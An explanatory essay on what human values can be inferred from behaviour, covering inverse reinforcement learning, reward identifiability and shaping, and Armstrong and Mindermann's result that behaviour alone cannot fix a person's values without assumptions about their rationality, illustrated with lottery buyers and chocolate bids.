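# Which Human Values Can Be Learned from Behaviour, and Under What Assumptions About Rationality

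## Inferring what people want from what they do

A person's behaviour depends on what they want and how well they pursue it. Learning someone's values from their behaviour requires separating these two influences, but the same behaviour is often consistent with several combinations of them. Economists face this problem when they estimate how much people value a product, as do computer scientists when they try to build machines that learn people's values from their behaviour and then act on those values.

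Two people who buy a lottery ticket every week can look the same to an observer but want different things. A ticket for Powerball, an American lottery, costs two dollars, and the odds of winning the jackpot are about 1 in 300 million. One buyer knows this and buys anyway because a few days of daydreaming about the jackpot are worth two dollars to them. The other wants only the money and believes the odds are far better than they are.

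Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2023), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, faced this problem in almost ten years of American sales figures. Sales rose over three times as much when the expected value of the jackpot rose by a dollar as when the ticket price fell by a dollar. From such responses they calculated that buyers give the jackpot 221 times the weight its true probability would justify, as if the odds were about 1 in 1.4 million. That weight could come from a mistaken belief about the odds or from the pleasure of anticipation. If the true chance of winning is q, a buyer who overestimates it 221-fold values the jackpot at 221q times what the money would be worth to them. A buyer who knows the true chance, but gets a further 220q times that worth from anticipation, values the jackpot the same.

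To estimate how much lottery spending comes from bias, Lockwood and colleagues needed more than sales data. They surveyed people about their enjoyment of the game, self-control, grasp of statistics and beliefs about the returns, and predicted that Americans would spend 43 percent less on lotteries if they were free of bias. They attributed the remaining spending to things like entertainment and anticipation. They warn that the prediction comes from correlations and does not measure what would happen if someone removed the biases. It also depends on a standard for being unbiased, which the researchers had to choose because sales figures could not supply one. They defined an unbiased person as having perfect self-control, correct beliefs about returns, and the financial and statistical skill of the best scorers in the sample.

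In formal work on this problem, a *policy*, written π, describes what a person would do in every situation. It covers whether they buy a ticket this week and whether they would buy one if the price doubled or the jackpot shrank. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. It represents the person's *values* (or preferences), meaning what they want for its own sake or as a means to something else. The daydreamer's reward function gives points for holding a ticket, and the other buyer's gives points only for money.

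A *planner*, p, is whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including their reasoning, heuristics and mistakes. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that may serve a person well even though it doesn't work out which choice is best, such as buying whenever the jackpot on the billboard passes 500 million dollars. A *bias* is a systematic departure from the choices that would best serve the person's values, such as always overrating small chances. Applying the planner to the reward function R produces the policy π, so p(R) = π, and any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is a *decomposition* of the policy. The two lottery buyers correspond to two decompositions of the same policy.

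An observer could tell both buyers the odds and see who stops. This test works if people use the odds they hear, which is itself an assumption about the planner. A buyer who keeps buying may enjoy the game or may have failed to take in the odds.

### From choices to a reward function

The traditional answer in economics is *revealed preference*, the idea that what people choose shows what they prefer. On this view, someone who takes tea when coffee is also on offer prefers tea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of theorems that formalise the idea. They show that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, a single numerical scale can represent those preferences, and the person acts as if to maximise the expected value on that scale. The method assumes that choices serve preferences, so anyone using it would conclude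 that the misinformed lottery buyer likes lottery tickets.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* extends this approach to behaviour that unfolds over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the computer searches for a policy that scores well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell reversed the task, starting from optimal behaviour and looking for the reward function behind it. Economists had already been studying nearly the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) proves that the two fields' standard models are mathematically the same.

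The observer begins with a record of the situations a person faced and the actions they took. Counting how often the person takes each action in each situation gives an estimate of their policy, and counting what happens next gives an estimate of the effects of those actions.

The observer then assumes a planner. In the simplest version the person always picks the action with the highest total expected reward, and counts reward one step later at only a fraction γ of its value now. A more forgiving version is *noisy rationality* (also called Boltzmann rationality), on which people choose better options more often but make random errors. If Q(s, a) is the total reward that the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, then the probability of that action is

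P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, they pick the best option almost every time. Observers usually also assume that the person's expectations match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust (2026) call a strong assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The second lottery buyer violates this assumption.

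The inference yields a reward function, or a set of them, under which the assumed planner would have produced the recorded behaviour. An observer can use it to predict what the person will do in new circumstances, or give it to a machine as its objective.

### What stays open even for a rational person

Suppose that the observer has the planner right, and the person chooses exactly as the model describes. Several reward functions still fit.

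Some reward functions that explain the same behaviour differ only in their units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent should not care whether its reward is counted in dollars or cents. Adding the same bonus to every situation also makes no difference, since the person collects it whatever they do. Four situations worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore call for the same behaviour as four worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment on a perfect chooser can tell these two sets of values apart, but both describe the same preferences. A more serious problem is that no such experiment can rule out total indifference, because a person who values everything equally may do anything.

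Random errors make preferences easier to infer. In the noisy model, an indifferent person would pick evenly among the options, so any steady leaning rules out indifference. The error rate also gives information about how strongly the person prefers one option to another. A perfect chooser's behaviour does not, because they always take the better option, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Inferring the strength of a preference from the error rate requires knowing β, because doubling every reward and halving β predicts the same choices.

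A less obvious ambiguity goes by the name of *reward shaping*. Take the lottery buyer again, with a purchase one week and the draw the next, and let γ be 0.9 per week. Now add 9 points of pleasure to every purchase and 10 points of disappointment to every draw. Seen from the moment of purchase, 10 points next week weigh 9 points today, so the additions cancel and the buyer's choices stay as they were. A person who feels the thrill and the let-down behaves exactly like a person who feels neither. In general, one can attach any number Φ(s) to each situation and replace the reward function by

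R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the situation that follows and E takes the average over what might follow. Every action available in a given situation gains or loses the same total, so the person ranks them as before. (Adding a constant everywhere is the special case in which Φ is the same for all situations.)

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how large this ambiguity is. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each situation, even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. If the chooser never errs, even more reward functions fit the behaviour, because any that makes the same actions best is consistent with it.

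Shaping does no harm as long as circumstances stay the same. But suppose the shop starts selling cards that give their result on the spot. The buyer who enjoys purchases and dreads draws now gains 9 points from buying without later losing 10 at the draw, and should buy more eagerly than the buyer who feels neither. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions which fit the same behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the consequences of actions change.

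The last ambiguity comes from observing the person in too few situations. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x and stays there. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, less than x and pass through y whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows roughly how the values of x and y compare.

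Watching the same person longer in the same circumstances sharpens the estimate of their policy but does not resolve the ambiguity from shaping. Watching them in new circumstances helps much more. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few experiments to recover a perfect chooser's reward function to any desired precision, except for its units, provided the chooser is not indifferent to everything. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations by offering choices between pairs, then offers choices between each remaining situation and gambles on those two. They call this much control unrealistic. In their more modest simulation, with a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10 points and five were worth 1, the best method confined to a single maze still misjudged some square by more than 5 points.

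Cao and colleagues show that observing a noisy chooser in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates in the same environment, removes the shaping ambiguity and leaves only an added constant undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that no amount of observation can determine that constant.

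Economists often assume a value for the reward of one action in each situation, for example by setting the value of not buying at zero. Kang calls this a normalisation, since it fixes rewards that the behaviour leaves undetermined without limiting which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because if the assumed values are wrong, the model still fits the recorded behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people do when circumstances change. Both are right about different uses of the model, but Rawat and Rust's objection matters more for learning what a person values, because no observation of the original behaviour would show that the assumed values are wrong.

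### Three things that learning someone's values can mean

Whether these ambiguities amount to failure depends on the observer's goal. The most demanding goal is to recover the whole reward function. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes this as learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a machine pursuing it more capably than people do could leave them better off than they would have made themselves. Imitating people does not require learning a utility function, but a machine that only imitates them can at best match them, mistakes included. To do better by people's own standards, it has to identify which of their actions were mistakes.

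A second aim is to settle particular claims about what a person wants. In the first maze, the agent heads for x from everywhere. Since it could have stopped on any square and stayed there, no square can be worth more to it than x. That claim holds under every reward function that fits the behaviour, even though the behaviour doesn't determine the value of y. Similarly, an observer could hope to settle the claim "This buyer would rather have the money than the daydream" without knowing how the buyer feels about music or marriage.

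The third aim, which researchers call narrow value learning, is to know enough to act well in one domain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise test for when that is possible. The data are sufficient for a task if all the reward functions that fit them lead to the same result in that task. Most kinds of data pass this test if the task is to find the best policy in the environment where the observer gathered the data. Route planning is a large-scale working example. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

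A complete and correct reward function would settle every particular claim about what a person wants and guide action in every domain. Behaviour can't fully identify that function, because it leaves at least the units of reward undetermined, and often much more. But it can still settle many of those claims and guide many tasks.

All of that assumes the planner is known, but with the lottery buyers the planner was in doubt. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are rarely perfectly optimal or noisily rational in the way their results require. When the observer has to infer the planner and the reward function together, the ambiguity becomes far worse, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot then reveal the whole of a person's values. If the first aim fails in this harder setting, can an observer still achieve the other two, establishing some of what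 a person wants and acting well on it, with assumptions about rationality much weaker than a full account of how the person thinks?

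## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal all of a person's values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer with no shortage of data. This observer knows what a person would do in every situation and what each action would lead to. Watching the person any longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action. The only task left is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function, without assuming anything about how rational the person is. (The paper first appeared in 2017, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published it in 2018.)

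### Every reward function fits every policy

Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given, so that p(R) = π. The definition does not require a planner to be good at getting what the person wants, or even for its output to depend on what the person wants. The second half of the theorem, which is just as easy to prove, is that any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function.

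A small example shows how little the observer learns from behaviour. Suppose a person buys a lottery ticket when the jackpot is large and skips it when the jackpot is small. With two situations and two actions, there are four possible policies: always buy, never buy, buy only when the jackpot is large, and buy only when it is small. Suppose also that in each situation the person wants either to buy or to skip, and gets 1 point for doing what they want and 0 otherwise. There are then four possible reward functions. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible planners.

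For any reward function, such as the one on which the person never wants to buy, a planner fits the behaviour if it assigns "buy only when the jackpot is large" to that reward function. It can assign anything to the other three, so 4³ = 64 planners fit. This count is the same for all four reward functions. An observer who initially thought all 256 planners equally likely, whatever the person wants, would therefore learn nothing from the behaviour about what the person wants.

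An observer can learn much more about the person's values if the planner is known. If the person always does what they want, only one reward function fits their behaviour, in which they want to buy when the jackpot is large and skip when it is small. If they always do the opposite of what they want, only the reverse reward function fits.

In terms of probability, the observer needs to know how likely the behaviour would be if the person had the values R:

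P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p).

The last factor is the probability of each planner. Without it, the observer cannot compute the sum or use it to compare reward functions. In the lottery example, if all planners are equally probable, the sum is 64/256, or one quarter, for every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. Here behaviour corresponds to what is, and the reward function to what ought to be. The parallel is closest for mistakes, because a record of someone's choices doesn't show which of them were errors, so an observer needs a standard of error from elsewhere. The parallel is looser if what a person wants is itself a fact about them, perhaps one that a study of their brain could uncover, since the theorem only concerns what behaviour reveals.

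Moving the walls of Amin and Singh's maze would not help the observer identify the person's reward function here. The observer already knows what the person would do in every maze, and for each reward function there is still a planner that would produce all of that behaviour.

### Three explanations that explain nothing

Some decompositions fit the behaviour only because they copy it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three of these *degenerate* pairs, which exist for any policy.

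The *indifferent* pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that produces the observed policy regardless. The *greedy* pair gives 1 point for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The *anti-greedy* pair reverses both parts, so that the person loses a point for whatever they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. For the lottery buyer they look like this:

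| Pair | Small jackpot: reward for buying, skipping | Large jackpot: reward for buying, skipping | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Skip if small, buy if large, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Pick the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Pick the lowest reward |

So the buyer might want nothing and act purely from habit, want only to do exactly what they do, or hate everything they do and do it anyway. The buyer never makes a mistake under the first two descriptions, but every choice is a mistake under the third.

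Economists' models allow something closely similar to the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer who assumes noisy rationality can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If someone buys a ticket in three weeks out of four, the reward is log 0.75 for buying and log 0.25 for skipping. The model then predicts that they will buy in three weeks out of four, which fits the record of their behaviour perfectly but adds nothing to it.

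More believable explanations of the same behaviour can also conflict. Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it keeps pressing a second button. Pressing the switch again returns it to the first. Three explanations fit every button press equally well. The machine's goal might be to press the first button, and the switch overrides that goal, much as coercive brain surgery might override a person's. Its goal might instead be to press the second button, and the switch frees it to do so, like a release from tiresome social obligations. Or the switch might change which button it finds rewarding.

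A reader of the essay objected that the framework may not apply to such a machine, since a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and nobody attributes preferences to a pen. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially ones people have not examined much, also shift with considerations that may or may not be relevant to them. The objection is a fair criticism of the machine as a model of a person, but it does not affect the theorem, which holds for any policy, including those of creatures that clearly have preferences.

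An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example from poker. Alice holds a full house that loses only if Bob has four tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and trust her cards, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is sensible under both explanations.

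Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the way Alice reaches her decision could show what she wants. If she works out the odds from the cards and calls because she expects to win, she wants the money. But an observer who could see her mental states would have to know which ones represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, and that requires further assumptions. In ordinary life, people would watch Alice in other games, such as one where she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but only because people already make many assumptions when they interpret each other.

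### The cost of acting on the wrong values

Suppose an assistant has to play Alice's next hand and has no idea whether she wants to win or lose. If it calls when she wants to lose, or folds when she wants to win, she gets the worst result available. If it flips a coin to decide, she gets, on average, half of what she could have had, whichever she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that something similar holds in general. Write V for the total reward that a policy can expect. The *regret* of a policy π, judged by a reward function R, is the gap between the best available policy and π:

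Reg(π, R) = max V(R) − V(π, R).

If every reward function remains possible, then for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

To see why, take the reward function R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and call their values M and m. If the assistant's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R, every policy's value changes sign, so the best policy earns −m, the assistant's policy earns −V, and the assistant's regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

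The proof comes from work on a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot whose reward signal may be faulty. The robot gets the highest possible reading when it stands in the shower, perhaps because water has short-circuited the sensor. It could leave and bake cakes instead, but the shower readings might be correct and the cake readings faulty. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot cannot tell which readings to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty sensor with the person's planner, since both convert the true reward into what the observer sees.

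*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related bound for proportional losses. It shows that if the set of candidate reward functions is rich enough, any policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. In the simplest example, one reward function rewards being in one place and another rewards being somewhere else, and no policy can do better in the worst case than alternate between them. The problem therefore arises whenever two conflicting goals both remain possible, even if the observer has ruled out others.

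These are worst cases, and the bounds don't show how likely they are. An assistant that thought Alice was 99 percent likely to want the money would call and would usually be right. But so far the observer has no basis for that 99 percent estimate.

Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the observed reward and the true reward. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper (2018) made the same point about their theorem on planners, found little new in it, and urged them to focus the paper on their discussion of simplicity.

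### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists and statisticians often use Occam's razor, which favours the simplest one. Infinitely many rules generate a sequence that begins 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people would bet on 10 as the next number because "add two" is the simplest rule. *No free lunch* theorems show that learning is impossible without assumptions, but a preference for simple hypotheses is usually enough to make it possible. The same preference might help identify a person's values, if the true account of them is also the simplest.

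To test this hope, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. They then compare the degenerate pairs with any other pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, including the true one.

Anyone who has a program for (p, R) can get the policy π by adding a short instruction to apply p to R. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair. Anyone who has a program for π can also build the degenerate pairs with a few more short instructions. For the indifferent pair, the instructions are to set all rewards to zero and follow π. For the greedy pair, they are to give 1 point for whatever π does, and then search for the action with the most points. Putting the two steps together gives

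K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the added instructions and doesn't depend on the person. A full description of a human being's behaviour would be enormous, and c is the length of a few lines of code. So the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest explanations there are.

More troublingly, the same method can reverse a person's values without changing the behaviour it predicts. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. If a person wants to be healthy and mostly succeeds, the negated pair describes someone who wants to be ill and mostly fails, making all the same choices. Because the two descriptions differ only by a couple of minus signs, simplicity gives an observer almost no grounds for preferring a person's values to their exact opposite.

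These results depend on the choice of programming language, because the same program can be short in one language and long in another. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward function, which would make them the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if it can express the steps of their argument briefly. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

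A pair that is "almost as simple" as another can still be much less probable, depending on the size of c. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's weight, so if the minus signs add 10 bits, the true pair would be about a thousand times as probable as its negative. However, the theorem doesn't establish which of the two is shorter, and this could depend on something as arbitrary as whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list or the smallest. If the choice of language determines which pair is more probable, the difference in probability isn't evidence about what anyone wants. The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted the theorem's novelty also complained that a draft of the paper put no upper limit on the constants, since a large constant would make the results much less informative.

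### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum complexity and that the negated pair is about as simple as the original. They also conjecture, without proof, that the reasonable decomposition, meaning one that fits human judgements about what is rational, is well above the minimum. If they are right, Occam's razor favours the degenerate pairs over the reasonable one. The draft submitted to NeurIPS treated this conjecture as an assumption, which the reviewer called strong and unjustified before accepting their explanation and raising the paper's score. A formal proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable decomposition, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that anyone who had such a definition would probably have solved the original problem already.

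They offer three kinds of evidence, the main one being that a reasonable decomposition has to contain a great deal of detail about people's biases. For example, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs have none of this detail, because on the greedy and indifferent accounts there are no errors to measure. Armstrong's later essay *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, so the rest has to come from elsewhere.

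Critics have found a gap in this argument. It shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest program that produces the policy. The policy is also complex, and it already contains much of the detail about anchoring. Anyone who knows what a person would bid after seeing every possible number also knows how strongly anchoring affects their bids for chocolate and for wine. The proof does not rule out that the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by first specifying what they want and how they think, in which case the reasonable pair would be about as simple as any other.

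The critics are right that the proof leaves this possibility open. The reasonable pair adds labels to the behaviour, marking the influence of the social security number as an error and a willingness to pay more for better chocolate as a taste. If some short rule could produce all of these labels from the behaviour, they would add almost no complexity and the conjecture would be false. A rule such as "any influence of irrelevant information is an error" is short only because it doesn't specify which information is irrelevant, which is the difficult part. The conjecture therefore seems plausible, but only on the grounds that nobody knows of such a rule.

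Armstrong and Mindermann's second kind of evidence is that people disagree about the labels. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's reports of their own values can even depend on the order of the questions. Choosing one decomposition over another therefore adds information about the person who chooses it.

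How much this adds depends on how many judgements there are. Picking one out of a thousand equally simple decompositions takes only about 10 bits, which is tiny compared with the complexity of a human being. Disagreement supports the conjecture only if a decomposition needs a very large number of separate judgements, perhaps one for each bias in each kind of situation. Disagreement also raises a problem unrelated to program length, because if reasonable people would label the same behaviour differently, there may be no single reasonable decomposition for Occam's razor to find.

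The remaining evidence is that people have long looked for a simple method without success. Economists tried revealed preference, which does not allow for mistakes. The philosopher John Rawls proposed *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, but this is too imprecise to serve as an algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record indicative, not a proof, which seems right because nobody has searched systematically through short programs, and a rule could be short and still be hard to find.

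Even if the conjecture is false, an observer could not reliably identify the reasonable pair by its simplicity. It would be among the simplest explanations, but so would the degenerate pairs and the negated pair. The choice among them would depend on small differences in program length, which vary with the programming language.

### Asking for more than simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity may be the wrong measure, because it ignores running time and a human brain has to make decisions quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add a penalty for running time to the length of the program, and conclude that neither helps. The indifferent planner never uses the reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner would be slow if it computed the reward for every possible action, since it would have to work out what the person would do each time. If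 it has access to the program that computes the rewards, it can instead detect that this program is only a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, but the part about the indifferent pair is hard to dispute.

Another suggestion is to limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. This fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs have some of the simplest planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but allows hybrids, which treat some situations in the indifferent way and the rest in the greedy way. In one such hybrid, the lottery buyer skips small jackpots out of habit and buys when the jackpot is large because they want to do exactly that. Changing which situations are treated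 in each way can divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most suggestions of this type come from a wish to escape the theorem and have little to do with how people think.

Requiring the planner to be *effective*, meaning that the person does fairly well by their own values, rules out more. It removes the anti-greedy pair, in which the person always does the worst thing possible. It also removes the negation of any account in which people mostly get what they want, which rules out the person who longs to be ill. The greedy pair still remains, because a person who wants to do exactly what they do always gets what they want.

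To exclude the greedy pair as well, we must also require the reward function to be much simpler than the behaviour. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, describes Kosoy's proposal, which combines both requirements. Suppose that Alice picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large and varied basket. "Pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" and "pick red things" both fit her choices perfectly, but the second is shorter, so the method favours it. The method then rates how well her behaviour serves that goal by counting how many other policies would serve it better. This also excludes the indifferent pair, as long as the count includes ties, because every policy does equally well when nothing matters.

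This reply is the most promising, and it does rule out all the degenerate pairs. It assumes that people's values are simple and that people are good at pursuing them. Consider a man who swears off the lottery every Sunday and buys a ticket every Friday. "He wants lottery tickets" is a shorter explanation than "He wants to stop but lacks the willpower", and it implies that he pursues his goal well rather than badly. The method would therefore tend to favour the first explanation whether or not it was true. Soto expects a preference for simple goals to separate people's values from their shortcomings, because the shortcomings should be harder to describe, but we cannot confirm this by watching people.

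A broader objection is that the result proves too much, because similar reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists also divide what they observe into laws of nature and initial conditions, and one could construct a degenerate pair in which the initial conditions list everything that will ever happen and the laws do nothing. Nobody concludes that physics is impossible. A good enough prior overcomes every other no free lunch theorem, so on this view it should overcome this one too.

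Armstrong argues in his essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that choosing between two theories that make the same predictions has different consequences in physics and in the study of values. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations say it will go. Occam's razor favours Einstein's theory, but an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites. Two accounts of a person's values can also predict all of the same behaviour, but a machine that tried to satisfy one would act very differently from a machine that tried to satisfy the other. A reader of the essay gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. A machine could conclude that this person would rather not need the coffee and help them cut down. It could also conclude that they are making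 a mistake by avoiding heroin, because people who try it go on to behave as if they want it.

The reply still leaves physics with a version of the problem. How we divide the world into laws and initial conditions affects what we conclude would have happened if things had started differently, and predictions about what did happen can't settle that division. But physicists can often set up the different starting conditions and see what happens. An observer who knows a person's whole policy has no experiment left to run, because the policy already includes what the person would do in every possible experiment.

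Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a good enough prior would solve the problem, and they believe that people rely on one whenever they judge what somebody else wants. But they argue that simplicity alone is not such a prior, and that whatever the observer adds to it will be a *normative assumption*, a claim about people's values or rationality that observing them cannot establish. Examples include the requirements that people be effective, that their values be simple, and that their planners and reward functions be equally complex. The speed requirement concerns computation, not what people want or how well they pursue it, which helps to explain why it does not help solve the problem.

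Armstrong and Mindermann see a large space between assuming only simplicity and assuming a complete model of how people choose. They still hope that a few modest assumptions, with enough data, would be enough to infer the rest. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines one modest assumption, that the person is still learning but learns well enough that their average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes this can work out which action the person prefers in each situation. In general, though, the observer cannot tell how the remaining actions compare, because someone who learns to choose well may give no sign of how they rank the options they reject.

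## Why some values can be learned when the whole set cannot

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can recover a person's whole reward function from behaviour without assuming something about how that person thinks. Their result doesn't rule out learning some of what the person wants. For example, an observer who can't tell how someone would rank every possible life may still establish that the person would rather not be in pain.

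But with no assumptions, even the claim about pain cannot be learned from behaviour. Under some reward function the person likes pain, and by the theorem there is a planner that produces all their behaviour from that reward function, including their visits to the dentist. The same argument applies to any claim that is true under some reward functions and false under others, so the theorem applies to each value separately as well as to the whole set.

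Learning someone's values from their behaviour always requires some assumption about their rationality, but for some values a very weak assumption may be enough. For example, an observer may be able to conclude that someone dislikes pain by assuming only that they don't constantly work against their own wishes. But to conclude that the person slightly prefers one brand of tea to another, the observer may need to know how packaging, habit and shelf position affect them.

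### The identified set

To make this precise, let 𝒫 be the set of planners that the observer is willing to consider, which we can call the *admissible* planners. The *identified set* contains every reward function that could have produced the observed policy π through one of them:

I(𝒫) = {R : p(R) = π for some p in 𝒫}.

A claim about the person's values is *learnable* if it holds for every reward function in this set.

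The lottery buyer buys a ticket when the jackpot is large and skips it when the jackpot is small. If all 256 planners are admissible, the identified set contains all four possible reward functions. If the observer assumes that the person does what they want when the jackpot is large, and assumes nothing about small jackpots, two reward functions remain. In one, the person wants a ticket only when the jackpot is large, and in the other they always want one. Both include wanting a ticket when the jackpot is large, so that value is learnable. The observer still can't tell whether the person wants a ticket when the jackpot is small, because skipping it could be a mistake.

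Ruling out planners can remove reward functions from the identified set but never add any, so every learnable claim stays learnable and others may become learnable. This makes strong assumptions tempting. For example, an observer who assumes that the buyer never errs can determine what the buyer wants in both situations.

The observer may have ruled out the true planner. Suppose that the buyer would rather never buy a ticket, but gives in when billboards advertise a huge jackpot. An observer who trusts choices about large jackpots has excluded the true explanation, so every reward function left in the set wrongly implies that the buyer wants those tickets. The observer cannot detect this error from the behaviour, because each remaining explanation fits it perfectly. Behaviour can reveal that at least one assumption is wrong only if the set is empty, which means that no admissible planner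 could have produced what the buyer did.

### Two bids for chocolate

Suppose a person bids for luxury chocolate in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Their best plan is to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to them. They bid €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark. Before each bid, the auctioneer reads out an irrelevant number, and anchoring pulls the bid towards it. The observer assumes that anchoring shifts each bid by at most €4, up or down, and that nothing else distorts the bids.

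The milk chocolate is then worth between €36 and €44 to the person, and the dark between €26 and €34. The gap between them is at least 36 − 34 = €2 and at most 44 − 26 = €18. Milk is worth more across that whole range, so we can learn that the person prefers it, but not whether they prefer it by at least €5, since the gap could be as small as €2.

If the bids had been €32 and €30, the same assumption would put the gap anywhere from −€6 to €10, and the observer could not tell which chocolate the person prefers. In general, if the bids differ by g and each may be off by up to b, the true gap lies between g − 2b and g + 2b, so the observer can learn the ordering when g is greater than 2b. This requires b to be below €5 for bids of €40 and €30, and below €1 for bids of €32 and €30. With no limit on the shift, the observer cannot learn the ordering from either pair of bids.

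An ordering that isn't learnable in this sense may still be more likely than its reverse. If every shift between −€4 and €4 is equally likely, and the two shifts are independent, there is about a 72 percent chance that a person who bids €32 and €30 prefers milk. But that figure depends on a further assumption about how often shifts of each size occur.

The observer does not have to decide whether the drift towards the number is an error. Perhaps the person enjoys naming figures close to one they have just heard, and would pay up to €4 to do so. This explanation has a different planner and reward function, but it gives the same range for the value of the chocolate and the same conclusion about milk and dark. To recover the whole reward function, the observer would have to decide which explanation is right.

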